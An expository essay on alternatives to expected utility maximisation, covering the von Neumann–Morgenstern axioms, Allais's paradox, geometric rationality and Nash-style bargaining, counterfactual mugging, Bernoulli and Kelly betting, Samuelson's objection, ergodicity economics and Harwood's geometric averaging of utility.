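# Logarithmic and bargaining-based alternatives to expected utility maximisation

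## What does expected utility theory require, and where do the rival rules depart from it?

Expected utility theory is decision theory's orthodox account of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. The agent scores each possible outcome by how much it wants that outcome, weights each score by the outcome's probability, and takes the option with the largest sum. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its best-known foundation in 1944. Several rival rules keep the scores and probabilities but multiply where expected utility theory adds. Some come from gambling, where Kelly betting means choosing the size of each bet to maximise the expected logarithm of one's wealth. Others come from bargaining theory and treat a single agent's decision as a deal among its different interests or beliefs.

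### Lotteries and utilities

A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The word covers a raffle ticket, a medical treatment or a house move, provided someone can put numbers on the chances. A utility function u assigns a number to every outcome, higher for outcomes that the agent likes better. If a lottery L yields the outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its expected utility is

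EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) divides expected utility theory into a utility function, a probability function and an "aggregation norm" that combines them. The multiplying rules change the aggregation norm, and some of them also let one agent have several utility functions.

The utilities come from the agent's own preferences among lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), you prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This ordering doesn't show how far apart the options are in utility. To measure that, you consider a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until you are indifferent between the gamble and Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of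 the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. That makes it 3/4 if Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1, or 4 if they are assigned 1 and 5.

Nothing in your preferences favours one of these scales over the other, because utility has no natural zero or unit. You can change both, as when you convert Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, without changing how expected utility ranks the options. Because each person's scale is arbitrary in this way, comparing two people's utilities requires a further assumption. Two travellers could have identical preferences over the three cities, and over every gamble among them, while one thinks Cardiff is wonderful and the other thinks it is merely the least bad option. If a rule multiplies people's utilities together, its rankings depend on where each person's zero is set, but not on the units.

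Expected utility theory allows agents to be cautious about money. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an agent who prefers £100 for sure to a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of nothing and a 20 per cent chance of £1,000, although the lottery pays £200 on average. If £0, £100 and £1,000 have utilities of 0, 1 and 4 for this agent, the lottery has an expected utility of 0.8 and the sure sum a utility of 1, so the cautious choice maximises expected utility. Each extra pound adds less utility than the one before. Someone who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth makes the same choices as an expected utility maximiser whose utility function is the logarithm. A rule departs from the theory only if it produces choices that no utility function could reproduce.

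### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that, of any two lotteries, the agent likes one at least as much as the other. Transitivity requires that an agent who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. Philosophers have disputed both, but any rule that ranks options by assigning each a single number satisfies them. The argument over multiplying rules therefore concerns the other two axioms.

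Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. It rules out an outcome so terrible that no chance of it, however small, would be worth taking for a modest gain. Many people object to this because they would refuse any gamble that risked their life for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 note, and so accept a tiny chance of being killed by a car for the same prize. This is a good reply to people who think they never make such trades, but it is less persuasive to someone who thinks nobody ought to make them.

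Independence requires that mixing the same third lottery, at the same probability, into two options must not change which of them the agent prefers. In symbols, with {A, p; C, 1−p} for the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, and with p greater than zero:

A is at least as good as B exactly when {A, p; C, 1−p} is at least as good as {B, p; C, 1−p}.

The independence axiom rests on the idea that C makes no difference to the comparison. If C comes up, the agent gets C whichever option it chose; otherwise, only the comparison between A and B matters. The French economist Maurice Allais produced the most famous counterexample in 1953. In the encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and you choose first between L₁ and L₂ and then between L₃ and L₄.

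| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L₂ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L₃ | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L₄ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people choose L₂ over L₁ and L₃ over L₄. They do not want to risk leaving with nothing when they could have $2,400 for certain, but when they will probably leave with nothing anyway, a slightly larger risk seems worth the better prize. Yet within each pair the last column is the same for both options, and without that column the two pairs are identical. No assignment of utilities is therefore consistent with both preferences. If we subtract the shared 0.66u($2,400), preferring L₂ to L₁ means that 0.34u($2,400) is greater than 0.33u($2,500) + 0.01u($0). Preferring L₃ to L₄ means that 0.34u($2,400) is less than the same sum.

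### Adding and multiplying

The arithmetic expectation of a quantity x is the probability-weighted sum of its possible values:

E[x] = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ.

Expected utility is the arithmetic expectation of utility. The geometric expectation multiplies the values instead, and uses the probabilities as exponents:

G[x] = x₁^p₁ × x₂^p₂ × … × xₙ^pₙ.

A fair coin that pays 1 on heads and 16 on tails has an arithmetic expectation of ½ × 1 + ½ × 16 = 8.5. Its geometric expectation is 1^½ × 16^½, the square root of 16, which is 4. Averaging logarithms gives the same result, since the base-2 logarithms of 1 and 16 are 0 and 4, their average is 2, and 2² is 4. For positive values, the geometric expectation G and the arithmetic expectation E always satisfy ln G[x] = E[ln x]. Because a logarithm rises whenever its argument does, the option with the highest geometric expectation also has the highest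 expected logarithm. Scott Garrabrant, who named this family of ideas "geometric rationality" in posts from 2022, thinks the logarithm is an unhelpful detour. In *The Geometric Expectation* he observes that the geometric expectation of wealth is in dollars, whereas it is hard to say what a log-dollar would be.

The geometric average of a gamble is never higher than its arithmetic average. Harwood infers from this, in *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics*, that whenever geometric averaging favours a gamble over a sure thing, arithmetic averaging does too, but arithmetic averaging can favour a gamble when geometric averaging does not. For example, an arithmetic averager would choose the coin toss over a sure 5, while a geometric averager would take the 5.

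Moving the zero point can change which option has the higher geometric average, but not which has the higher arithmetic average. Adding 9 to every payoff in the last example makes the coin pay 10 or 25 and raises the sure sum to 14. The coin's geometric expectation is now about 15.8, so the geometric averager switches to the coin. The arithmetic averager still prefers the coin, comparing 17.5 with 14. Multiplying every payoff by ten would have changed neither choice. Any chance of a payoff of exactly zero makes the whole product zero, and the logarithmic version then breaks down, as Harwood notes, because zero has no logarithm. The scheme also has no place for negative payoffs. Money in hand has an obvious zero, which is one reason geometric averaging looks natural there, but utility as von Neumann and Morgenstern construct it has none.

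### Three multiplying rules

Three rules use this product, and they differ in what they multiply.

Geometric averaging over outcomes chooses the lottery with the highest

G[x] = ∏ᵢ xᵢ^pᵢ,

where ∏ stands for a product as Σ stands for a sum, and x is some quantity that the agent cares about. In Kelly betting x is wealth. Harwood proposes the same formula as a general criterion for ethical decisions, with x as the number of lives saved, the size of a population or utility itself.

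Geometric averaging across parties starts from several utility functions. A party is anything with a utility function of its own in the decision: a person, a part of one agent, a hypothesis about the world. Party j has the weight wⱼ, and the weights add up to 1. The rule first takes each party's expected utility in the ordinary way and then multiplies the results:

∏ⱼ ( Σᵢ pᵢuⱼ(xᵢ) )^wⱼ.

Garrabrant gives this as his formal definition of geometric rationality in *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, with the weights forming a probability distribution over utility functions. He says the definition applies only to that post; elsewhere he uses the term loosely, for any technique that tends to maximise a geometric expectation. If one party has all the weight, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility, so every expected utility maximiser whose utilities lie in a suitable range is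 also geometrically rational by this definition.

The remaining rule maximises a product of gains across hypotheses. Each hypothesis h about the world yields its own expectation Eₕ[U | π] of how well a plan π would turn out. Each also has a fallback dₕ, the amount it gets if the parties reach no agreement. The rule discards plans that leave any hypothesis below its fallback, and from the rest chooses the one with the highest

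∏ₕ ( Eₕ[U | π] − dₕ )^wₕ.

With equal weights, the exponents make no difference, so a plain product is enough. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, an explainer from December 2025, builds an expression of this form for a team whose members each have their own utility function and model of the world. Abram Demski's proposal, Geometric UDT, applies the idea to the hypotheses of one agent. The subtraction comes from the Nash bargaining solution, the standard formula for dividing the benefits of cooperation, and it solves the problem that the utilities have no fixed zero. Adding a constant to the utilities under one hypothesis raises the fallback by the same constant, so the gain doesn't change. The lack of a common unit doesn't matter either, because doubling one hypothesis's utilities multiplies every plan's score by the same factor.

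### Where the logarithm sits

Taking logarithms of the first two formulas brings out what separates them.

Over outcomes: Σᵢ pᵢ ln xᵢ

Across parties: Σⱼ wⱼ ln( Σᵢ pᵢuⱼ(xᵢ) )

Averaging over outcomes applies the logarithm to each xᵢ and then sums the results, weighted by their probabilities. That sum is an expected utility with ln x as the utility function, so the rule satisfies all four axioms as long as every xᵢ is positive. Averaging across parties applies the logarithm after the expectation over outcomes has been taken, so the total is no longer a sum weighted by the outcome probabilities. For the product of gains, the logarithm is likewise applied after an expectation has been taken under each hypothesis.

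Which axioms hold depends on where the rule applies the logarithm. Suppose that Ann and Ben carry equal weight, and that outcome A gives Ann a utility of 16 and Ben a utility of 1, while outcome B does the reverse. Each outcome scores √(16 × 1) = 4. A fair coin toss between A and B gives Ann and Ben an expected utility of 8.5 each, so it scores √(8.5 × 8.5) = 8.5. The pair are collectively indifferent between A and B, yet strictly prefer the toss to either. No expected utility maximiser can have that preference, because the average of two numbers never exceeds both of them. The preference also directly violates independence. Since A and B tie, mixing each of them half and half with A should preserve the tie, but A mixed with A is still A, which scores 4, while B mixed with A scores 8.5. Garrabrant accepts the result and names independence as the axiom he rejects. Continuity still holds, since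 the score changes smoothly as the probabilities change.

Preferences of this form are not hard to find. Schwarz discusses a case from the economist Mark Machina in which a mother with one treat and two children would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright.

If Ann and Ben had averaged in the opposite order, first geometrically between themselves within each outcome and then arithmetically over the coin, the toss would have scored 4 and independence would have held. Li, Rohde and Wakker (2026) discuss this dependence on order more generally in *The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question*. Whenever a decision has two dimensions, such as risk and time or risk and persons, the classical models add along both, so the order of aggregation makes no difference. Models that relax this additive structure give different answers for different orders,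 and Li and colleagues complain that most papers choose one order without discussing it.

Geometric averaging over outcomes can violate continuity and independence when an outcome is worth zero. Suppose three outcomes are worth 16, 4 and 0. A mixture of 16 and 0 is worth 0 if there is any chance of 0, and 16 otherwise, so no mixture is worth exactly 4, as continuity requires. Independence fails because 16 beats 4, but the two tie once each is given the same 1% chance of 0. When every outcome is worth more than zero, the rule is consistent with expected utility theory. A commenter under *The Geometric Expectation* similarly says that a geometric expectation of utility is another way of representing von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences, and that only a geometric expectation of expected utilities goes beyond them.

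### Policies and counterfactual mugging

An agent that will learn something before it acts can choose a policy, a plan that specifies what to do for every observation it might make. An updateful agent revises its probabilities after each observation and uses the revised probabilities to evaluate the available acts, while an updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before any observation. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is the expected utility version of updateless choice. Under UDT, the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility according to its prior, the probabilities it held at the start.

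Choosing a plan before an observation usually leads to the same act as choosing after it. For example, taking an umbrella if it rains looks like a good plan both before and after the agent sees rain. The two methods can disagree when what the agent would do after one observation affects what it receives after another, and Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) is the standard case.

Omega, a being that predicts decisions reliably and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000 only if it predicts that you would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails. Nesov stipulates that you knew nothing of the game until after the toss, so you could not have signed a contract to pay, and that you will never meet Omega again.

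Only one observation calls for a decision, so there are two policies to compare, paying when asked and refusing when asked. Before the toss, the expected value of paying is ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and that of refusing is zero. Once the coin has landed tails, paying costs $100 and earns nothing. If utility is measured in dollars, an updateful agent refuses and an agent following UDT pays. Both maximise expected utility, but the updateful agent sets the probability of heads to zero, while the UDT agent still uses one half when choosing. Under the paying policy, the agent in the tails world loses $100 and the agent in the heads world receives $10,000.

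## Why does maximising the expected logarithm win in repeated betting, and does that make it rational?

### Bernoulli's logarithm

The logarithm entered the theory of choice in 1738, in a Latin paper by the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, titled in English *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*. Mathematicians of his day valued a gamble at its average payout. Bernoulli imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The average payout is 10,000 ducats, but Bernoulli thought the poor man would be wise to sell the ticket for 9,000 and a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. He concluded that the value of a gamble depends on the utility of the money to the person taking the risk.

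Bernoulli assumed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what the person already owns. If wealth x grows by dx, utility grows by b·dx/x for some constant b. Adding up these increments gives a logarithm, u(x) = b ln x plus a constant. An extra ducat then adds twice as much utility for someone with 100 ducats as for someone with 200. Bernoulli thought this held for most people but allowed for exceptions, such as a prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom.

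It follows that people should value a gamble by the geometric expectation of their total wealth after it. Suppose two players with 100 ducats each stake 50 on a fair coin. Each will finish with 50 or 150, and √(50 × 150) is about 86.6, so playing is equivalent to losing more than 13 ducats. For a player who started with 200, it would be equivalent to losing only about 6. Bernoulli used the same arithmetic to explain insurance. A merchant awaits a cargo worth 10,000 rubles on a route where five ships in a hundred sink, and an insurer asks 800 rubles although the average loss is only 500. The merchant should pay if the rest of his fortune is below about 5,043 rubles, and the insurer should offer the policy only if he owns at least 14,243, so the contract can benefit both of them.

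The problem that prompted the paper came from Bernoulli's cousin Nicolas. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays Paul one ducat if that takes one toss, two if it takes two, four if it takes three, doubling with each extra toss. Every possible length of the game adds half a ducat to Paul's average winnings, so the average is infinite, but any sensible person would gladly sell the chance for twenty ducats. With logarithmic utility, the game is worth two ducats to someone who owns nothing, about four to someone with 100 and about six to someone with 1,000. Gabriel Cramer had already found a similar solution in 1728, using the square root of money instead of its logarithm, so the logarithm isn't the only function that solves the puzzle. Thorp (2006) also points out that a modified version of the game has infinite expected utility even with the logarithm, because logarithmic utility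 has no upper limit.

### Kelly's growth rate

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, reached the same formula without assuming anything about the value of money. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games between evenly matched teams while bookmakers are still offering even money. Noise sometimes makes the wire report the wrong winner. Kelly asked how much of his capital the gambler should stake on each game if he can reinvest his winnings.

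Say the wire is right with probability 0.6 and the gambler always stakes the fraction f of what he has. A win multiplies his wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After N bets, of which he has won W and lost L, his wealth is (1 + f)^W (1 − f)^L times what he started with. The logarithm of that number, divided by N, is his average growth per bet:

(W/N) ln(1 + f) + (L/N) ln(1 − f).

By the law of large numbers, W/N approaches 0.6 and L/N approaches 0.4 as the bets go on. Growth per bet therefore approaches

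g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f),

which is the expected logarithm of the factor by which a single bet multiplies wealth. It is highest where its slope is zero, and that happens when 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), or f = 0.2. The gambler should stake 20 per cent of his capital each time. His log growth is then about 0.020 a bet, or roughly 2 per cent. For any even-money bet that he wins with probability p greater than one half, the same steps give a stake of 2p − 1.

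The gambler can get the same result as betting 20 per cent by betting everything, with 60 per cent of his capital on the team the wire names and 40 per cent on the other. The winning side pays double, so he ends with 1.2 or 0.8 times his capital. Kelly showed that if the bookmaker takes no cut, splitting capital in proportion to the probabilities is best whatever odds the bookmaker posts. Kelly betting can therefore also be read as dividing wealth among hypotheses. In base-two logarithms, the gambler's growth is 0.029 a bet, which is exactly the rate at which the noisy wire transmits information in Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The title of Kelly's paper refers to this equality.

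The table compares four stakes on this bet, with wealth as a multiple of the starting sum.

| Stake | Log growth per bet | Mean wealth after 20 bets | Median wealth after 20 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| 20% | 0.020 | 2.2 | 1.50 |
| 40% | −0.002 | 4.7 | 0.95 |
| 100% | minus infinity | 38 | 0 |

Expected wealth keeps rising with the stake. A gambler who bets everything each time has an expected wealth of about 38 times the start, against 2.2 times for the Kelly bettor. But all of that expected wealth comes from the one sequence in which he wins all twenty bets and leaves with about a million times his money. This has a probability of 0.6²⁰, or about 0.004 per cent, and in every other case he is ruined. At a stake of 40 per cent, just above the break-even stake of about 39 per cent, typical wealth shrinks even though every bet is in the gambler's favour.

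### What Kelly and Breiman proved

Kelly proved that if two gamblers bet for ever, the one who stakes the growth-maximising fraction of his money will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of one who stakes any other fixed fraction, and stay ahead. The bets must be independent, and the gambler must know the probabilities and be able to reinvest his winnings and vary his stake. In Kelly's example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, he should maximise his expected winnings on each bet, because his gains add up instead of compounding.

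Kelly acknowledged that his argument covered only rivals who bet the same way every time, and that a gambler who adjusted the stake to past results might conceivably do better. Breiman's *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961) extended the comparison to such gamblers for repeated independent plays of a game with finitely many outcomes, assuming that money is infinitely divisible. Let S*ₙ be the log-maximiser's fortune after n plays and Sₙ the fortune of a rival using any strategy, including one that depends on all past results. With probability one, the ratio Sₙ/S*ₙ converges to a finite limit, and the expected value of that limit is at most 1. If the rival never risks total ruin and its shortfalls in expected log growth relative to the log-maximiser add up to infinity, the limit is 0, meaning that the log-maximiser's fortune grows without bound relative to the rival's.

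These results are compatible with the table's large difference in mean wealth. Each bet multiplies the ratio of the all-in gambler's wealth to the Kelly bettor's by 2/1.2 with probability 0.6 and by zero otherwise. The expected multiplier is exactly 1, so the expected ratio stays constant, although the actual ratio goes to zero with probability one.

Breiman's other main theorem concerns the time needed to reach a target fortune. As the target grows, the log-maximiser's expected number of plays becomes no higher than under any other strategy. For smaller targets a rival may be quicker, but never by more than a constant that doesn't depend on the target. The theorem requires a favourable game and a technical condition on payoffs that common games usually meet. *Optimal strategies for repeated games* extends the work of Kelly and Breiman beyond games with a finite list of outcomes.

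Other strategies can be better than the log rule for reaching a target by a deadline. Suppose you have $100, need $200, and can make one even-money bet with a 0.6 probability of winning. Staking everything gives you a 60 per cent chance of reaching $200, while the Kelly stake leaves you with at most $120. *A Comment on Geometric Mean Portfolios* corrects the claim, made in an earlier article in the same journal, that the log rule maximises the chance of passing a given wealth in a fixed time.

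The log rule's advantage does not always appear soon. In the 20-bet example, the Kelly bettor has about a 40 per cent chance of finishing below where he started, though in many of those cases he is down by less than half a per cent. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* presents theory and evidence that in risky business ventures and undiversified speculative investments the "long run" can be quite long. When risk is low, a moderate number of plays may be enough.

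### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted that the log-maximiser almost surely ends up ahead, but denied that this gives everyone a reason to bet that way. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), he had warned against committing to a long series of favourable bets merely because a large gain is virtually certain, since the improbable loss may be enormous. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), he applied this objection to the log rule, rejecting the belief that maximising the geometric mean at each stage of a long sequence also maximises, or nearly maximises, the expected utility of final wealth.

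The example above shows why that belief is wrong. An agent whose utility is the number of dollars it has prefers staking everything to Kelly betting when there are 20 bets, and prefers it even more strongly when there are 20,000, because each bet multiplies the all-in gambler's mean wealth by 1.2 and the Kelly bettor's by 1.04. As the number of bets grows, the probability that the Kelly bettor finishes richer approaches 1, but staking everything still has the higher expected utility for this agent.

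The same thing happens with people who are more cautious than the logarithm. Take an agent with utility −1/w, where w is wealth as a multiple of the starting sum. Each Kelly bet multiplies the expected value of 1/w by

0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

Expected utility therefore remains at −1 however long the game lasts. This agent regards a million Kelly bets as exactly as good as never betting, even though the bets would almost certainly make it very rich. The small chance of ending up with close to nothing, where −1/w is hugely negative, offsets the likely gains. Given the choice, the agent would stake about 10 per cent. It understands the probabilities, and it would be odd to call it irrational for caring more than a Kelly bettor does about the bad outcomes.

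Samuelson opens *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979) by readily granting that the log-maximiser will beat him with a probability that approaches one as the number of plays grows. But he chose his bets to suit his own taste for risk. According to Ross (1999), some writers had inferred from the growth theorem that any other choice was irrational, and Samuelson answered that convergence in probability is too weak to support such a strong conclusion.

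William Ziemba, a financial modeller who had long defended Kelly betting and corresponded with Samuelson about it, gave the fullest reply in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (2016). He agrees that maximising expected log wealth maximises expected utility only for someone with logarithmic utility, and denies that Kelly's supporters ever claimed otherwise. He also agrees that a long run of good bets can end badly, and illustrates this with a simulation that he and Donald Hausch published in 1986. An investor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 independent bets, each of which returns $1.14 on average for every dollar staked. Over 1,000 trials, the median Kelly bettor finished with $17,269, and 166 passed $100,000. But 130 finished no better off than they had begun, and the unluckiest was left with $18.

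Ziemba's practical answer is to bet less. Half Kelly means staking half the Kelly amount, and in the same simulation it raised the share of investors who came out ahead from 87 to 95 per cent. The worst result improved to $145, but the median fell to $8,043 and only one investor passed $100,000. In the 0.6 bet, half Kelly is the 10 per cent stake, which keeps about three quarters of the growth. This is sensible advice for many people, but someone who follows it is no longer maximising growth and is weighing growth against safety, as Samuelson said people should.

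Harry Markowitz, whom Ziemba quotes, replies with a narrower claim. If one of two portfolios has a higher expected log return, then with probability one the investor who holds it eventually becomes richer and stays richer for ever. Markowitz thinks it unobjectionable to say that this portfolio "does better" in the long run, but he adds that an investor with a finite life and bills to pay need not choose it. David Luenberger studied investors who care only about the tail of an infinite sequence, meaning features of their wealth that no finite run of luck could alter. In simple cases these investors maximise expected log wealth, and in others they trade it off against the variance of log wealth. Luenberger's result justifies the log rule, but only for investors with that unusual preference. Ziemba himself says the theory has little to do with most applications, where time is long but finite.

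Edward Thorp used Kelly's rule in blackjack after Shannon showed him Kelly's paper in 1960, and Ziemba counts Warren Buffett and George Soros among those who invest as if they followed it. Such examples are weak evidence for the rule, because nobody compiles a list of the investors who concentrated their money in a few bets and lost everything.

### Ergodicity economics

Ole Peters, of the London Mathematical Laboratory, has revived the growth argument under the name "ergodicity economics". A quantity is ergodic if its average over many parallel copies of a process equals its average along a single long run. In Peters's best-known example, which Harwood works through, you start with $100 and someone tosses a fair coin. Heads raises your wealth by 50 per cent and tails cuts it by 40 per cent. After one toss you have either $150 or $60, so the mean is $105, a gain of 5 per cent.

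If you stake everything you own on every toss, a head and a tail together multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical factor per toss is the square root of that, about 0.949, so you typically lose about 5 per cent a toss. After 30 tosses, mean wealth is 4.3 times the starting amount, but the median player has only about a fifth of the original money, and fewer than three in ten are ahead. Players in a very large group could each receive something close to the mean by agreeing to share their winnings, but a lone player cannot do this.

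Peters's remedy depends on what he calls the dynamics of the gamble. Under additive dynamics, you win $50 or lose $40 on each toss, however much you own. Your gains average $5 a toss over the long run, so expected value is a good guide to what will happen to you. (Harwood notes that the proof assumes your wealth can fall below zero without bankrupting you for good.) Under multiplicative dynamics, the stakes are proportional to your wealth, and changes in the logarithm of your wealth add up from toss to toss. Maximising growth over time therefore means treating money linearly in the additive case and logarithmically in the multiplicative one.

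The multiplicative half of this advice is Kelly betting. In Peters's coin game, the Kelly bettor risks a quarter of his wealth on each toss, which multiplies his total wealth by 1.125 if he wins and 0.9 if he loses. His wealth then grows by about 0.6 per cent a toss, so the gamble is worth taking at that size. Peters's 2011 paper *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* describes his solution to the paradox as "mathematically equivalent" to Bernoulli's. He objects to Bernoulli's reasons because he thinks a free choice of utility function can be used to excuse reckless gambling, whereas growth rates don't depend on personal preference.

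In *Expected-utility maximizers don't maximize utility*, Peters and Hulme use this to attack expected utility theory itself. They argue that because utility rises with wealth, anyone who is sure to have more wealth in the long run is also sure to have more utility. In their example, an investor puts a multiple l of her wealth into an asset with average return μ and volatility σ, and can borrow without interest. Growth is highest at l = μ/σ². An expected utility maximiser chooses l = μ/(ησ²), where η measures her aversion to risk and η = 1 corresponds to logarithmic utility. With a return of 5 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent, the growth-maximiser invests 1.25 times her wealth, while an investor with η = 2 invests 0.625 times hers.

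Peters and Hulme conclude that expected utility maximisers destroy their wealth outside a "small range" of l, between 0 and 2μ/σ². But by their formula, every investor with η above one half falls inside that range. Investors more cautious than those who maximise expected log wealth also get richer, but more slowly.

The main argument is no stronger, because it restates the theorem of Kelly and Breiman, and Samuelson's objection applies to it unchanged. Being sure to have more utility in the long run means that one path eventually moves ahead and stays there, but any game with a fixed end might stop before then. Peters and Hulme grant that in a finite simulation the expected utility maximiser may finish with more. Someone who valued dollars linearly and knew that the game would stop after 20 bets would take the 0.004 per cent chance of a million-fold gain, and if she lost, she would have no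 reason to think she had misjudged the odds. We find her behaviour absurd because, as Bernoulli said in 1738, hardly anyone values money that way.

Economists have also disputed whether ergodicity economics describes people's actual behaviour. Harwood cites Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang's *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem* (2020) for this criticism and sets the question aside because he wants to know how people ought to choose.

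### An experiment on gambling behaviour

Peters's ergodicity economics makes the testable prediction that the same person will behave as if utility were linear when gambles are additive and logarithmic when they are multiplicative. Economists usually treat a utility function as a fact about the person, so it should stay the same in both settings.

Meder and colleagues tested this in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021) by having people choose among gambles under both dynamics. Their subjects' choices fitted a roughly logarithmic utility function under multiplicative dynamics and a roughly linear one under additive dynamics. They also simulated many repetitions of the experiment to check that these utility functions make wealth grow fastest in their respective settings. They regard the shift between the two as their main result, because a good fit to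 the logarithm alone could reflect a fixed attitude to risk. They claim the logarithmic fit only for the subjects they tested.

The result counts against the idea that each person applies one fixed utility curve to every gamble. A defender of expected utility can reply that utility applies to a person's outcome after the whole sequence, so her attitude to a single gamble may reasonably depend on what comes after it.

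In any case, how people choose doesn't settle how they should choose. Many people violate the independence axiom in Allais's problem, but their number alone doesn't refute the axiom. Similarly, Kelly's theorem would still be true if Meder's subjects had bet far too much. Drawing a conclusion about rationality from their behaviour requires the further premise that people ought to want growth, which Samuelson denied.

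### Kelly betting as expected utility

The logarithm of final wealth equals the logarithm of starting wealth plus the logarithms of the factors by which each bet multiplies wealth. Someone with logarithmic utility for final wealth can therefore maximise expected utility by maximising the expected logarithm of her wealth after each bet, without looking ahead. In the 0.6 game she stakes 20 per cent of her current wealth on every bet, however many rounds the game has, just as Kelly's gambler does.

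Kelly would have explained those choices differently. He wrote that his gambler uses logarithms because they add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them, and not because of how the gambler values money. But expected utility theory constrains only preferences, not the reasons behind them, so Kelly betting on wealth is still a special case of it. The theory equally permits the all-in gambler and the agent with utility −1/w. Kelly betting suits people whose utility for money is close to logarithmic, or who care above all about growth over a long series of compounding bets. The growth argument applies only to things that compound, such as reinvested money, so it doesn't directly support taking the logarithm of utility itself.

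## What happens if utility itself is averaged geometrically?

The growth theorems concern wealth, but Harwood applies geometric averaging to whatever a person ultimately cares about, including the goodness of the world. He addresses his criterion mainly to consequentialists, who judge actions by how good their consequences are and usually assume that an uncertain option is worth its expected utility.

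Harwood had explored the idea in a 2024 forum post, *Should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility*, hoping to find a satisfactory replacement for expected utility. He ended up ambivalent, finding that problems geometric averaging removed in one place reappeared elsewhere, which he compared to "pushing around a lump under the carpet". In his paper, he argues for the rule more firmly but lists the same drawbacks.

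### Is this only a change of utility function?

The obvious objection is that Harwood has only relabelled the utility function, since his rule matches expected utility theory with ln u in place of u when u is positive.

Many other means can be translated in the same way. Take any continuous function f that always rises with x, average f(x) over the lottery, and convert the result back to the original scale:

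M[x] = f⁻¹( E[f(x)] ).

M is the arithmetic mean if f(x) = x, the geometric mean if f(x) = ln x, and the harmonic mean if f(x) = −1/x. For a fair coin that pays 1 or 16, the three means are 8.5, 4 and about 1.9. Converting back never changes the order of two lotteries, so ranking them by M is the same as ranking them by expected utility with f as the utility function. The cautious bettor with utility −1/w, who thought a million Kelly bets no better than none, therefore ranks bets by the harmonic mean of wealth.

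The translation also works in reverse. If an expected utility maximiser has utility function u, we can define v = eᵘ. The geometric average of v is e raised to the power E[u], so she also maximises the geometric average of v. We can't tell from her choices among lotteries which description is correct.

Harwood replies that valuing outcomes and averaging over them are separate decisions. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on how good every outcome is. They make the same choices whenever they know what will happen, but under uncertainty Alice averages arithmetically and Bob geometrically. Harwood finds it strange to say that Bob must really have a different utility function. Or suppose a woman decides that her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, and then averages that utility geometrically. We could describe her as an arithmetic averager of ln(ln(wealth)), but only someone who already considered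 arithmetic averaging fundamental would want to.

Harwood adds that a logarithmic utility function implies a claim about value that a geometric averager needn't accept. If the value of a population is the logarithm of its size, saving a life is worth less when ten billion people are alive than when nine billion are. A geometric averager can hold that every life adds the same value and still be cautious about gambling with lives.

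A commenter on *Should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility* objected that utility is by definition the function whose ordinary expectation a person's choices maximise, so nobody can maximise its geometric expectation instead. If he were writing down goodness values for a robot that would act on his behalf, he said, he would first ask which average it was going to use, and he would choose different numbers for each method to get the same behaviour. Harwood replied that he was using "utility" to mean how good an outcome is, and that working out how to measure goodness is a job for moral philosophers.

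The two of them disagree because they mean different things by utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derive utilities from an agent's choices among gambles, so the numbers already reflect her attitude to risk. Averaging them geometrically would count her caution twice. If utility instead means goodness, and we can measure goodness without asking about gambles, then we still have to decide how cautious to be with it. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) distinguishes expected value theory, which ranks options by their expected moral value, from expected utility theory, which lets utility be any increasing function of moral value. In those terms, Harwood rejects expected value theory, but his rule is a form of expected utility theory as long as all values are positive.

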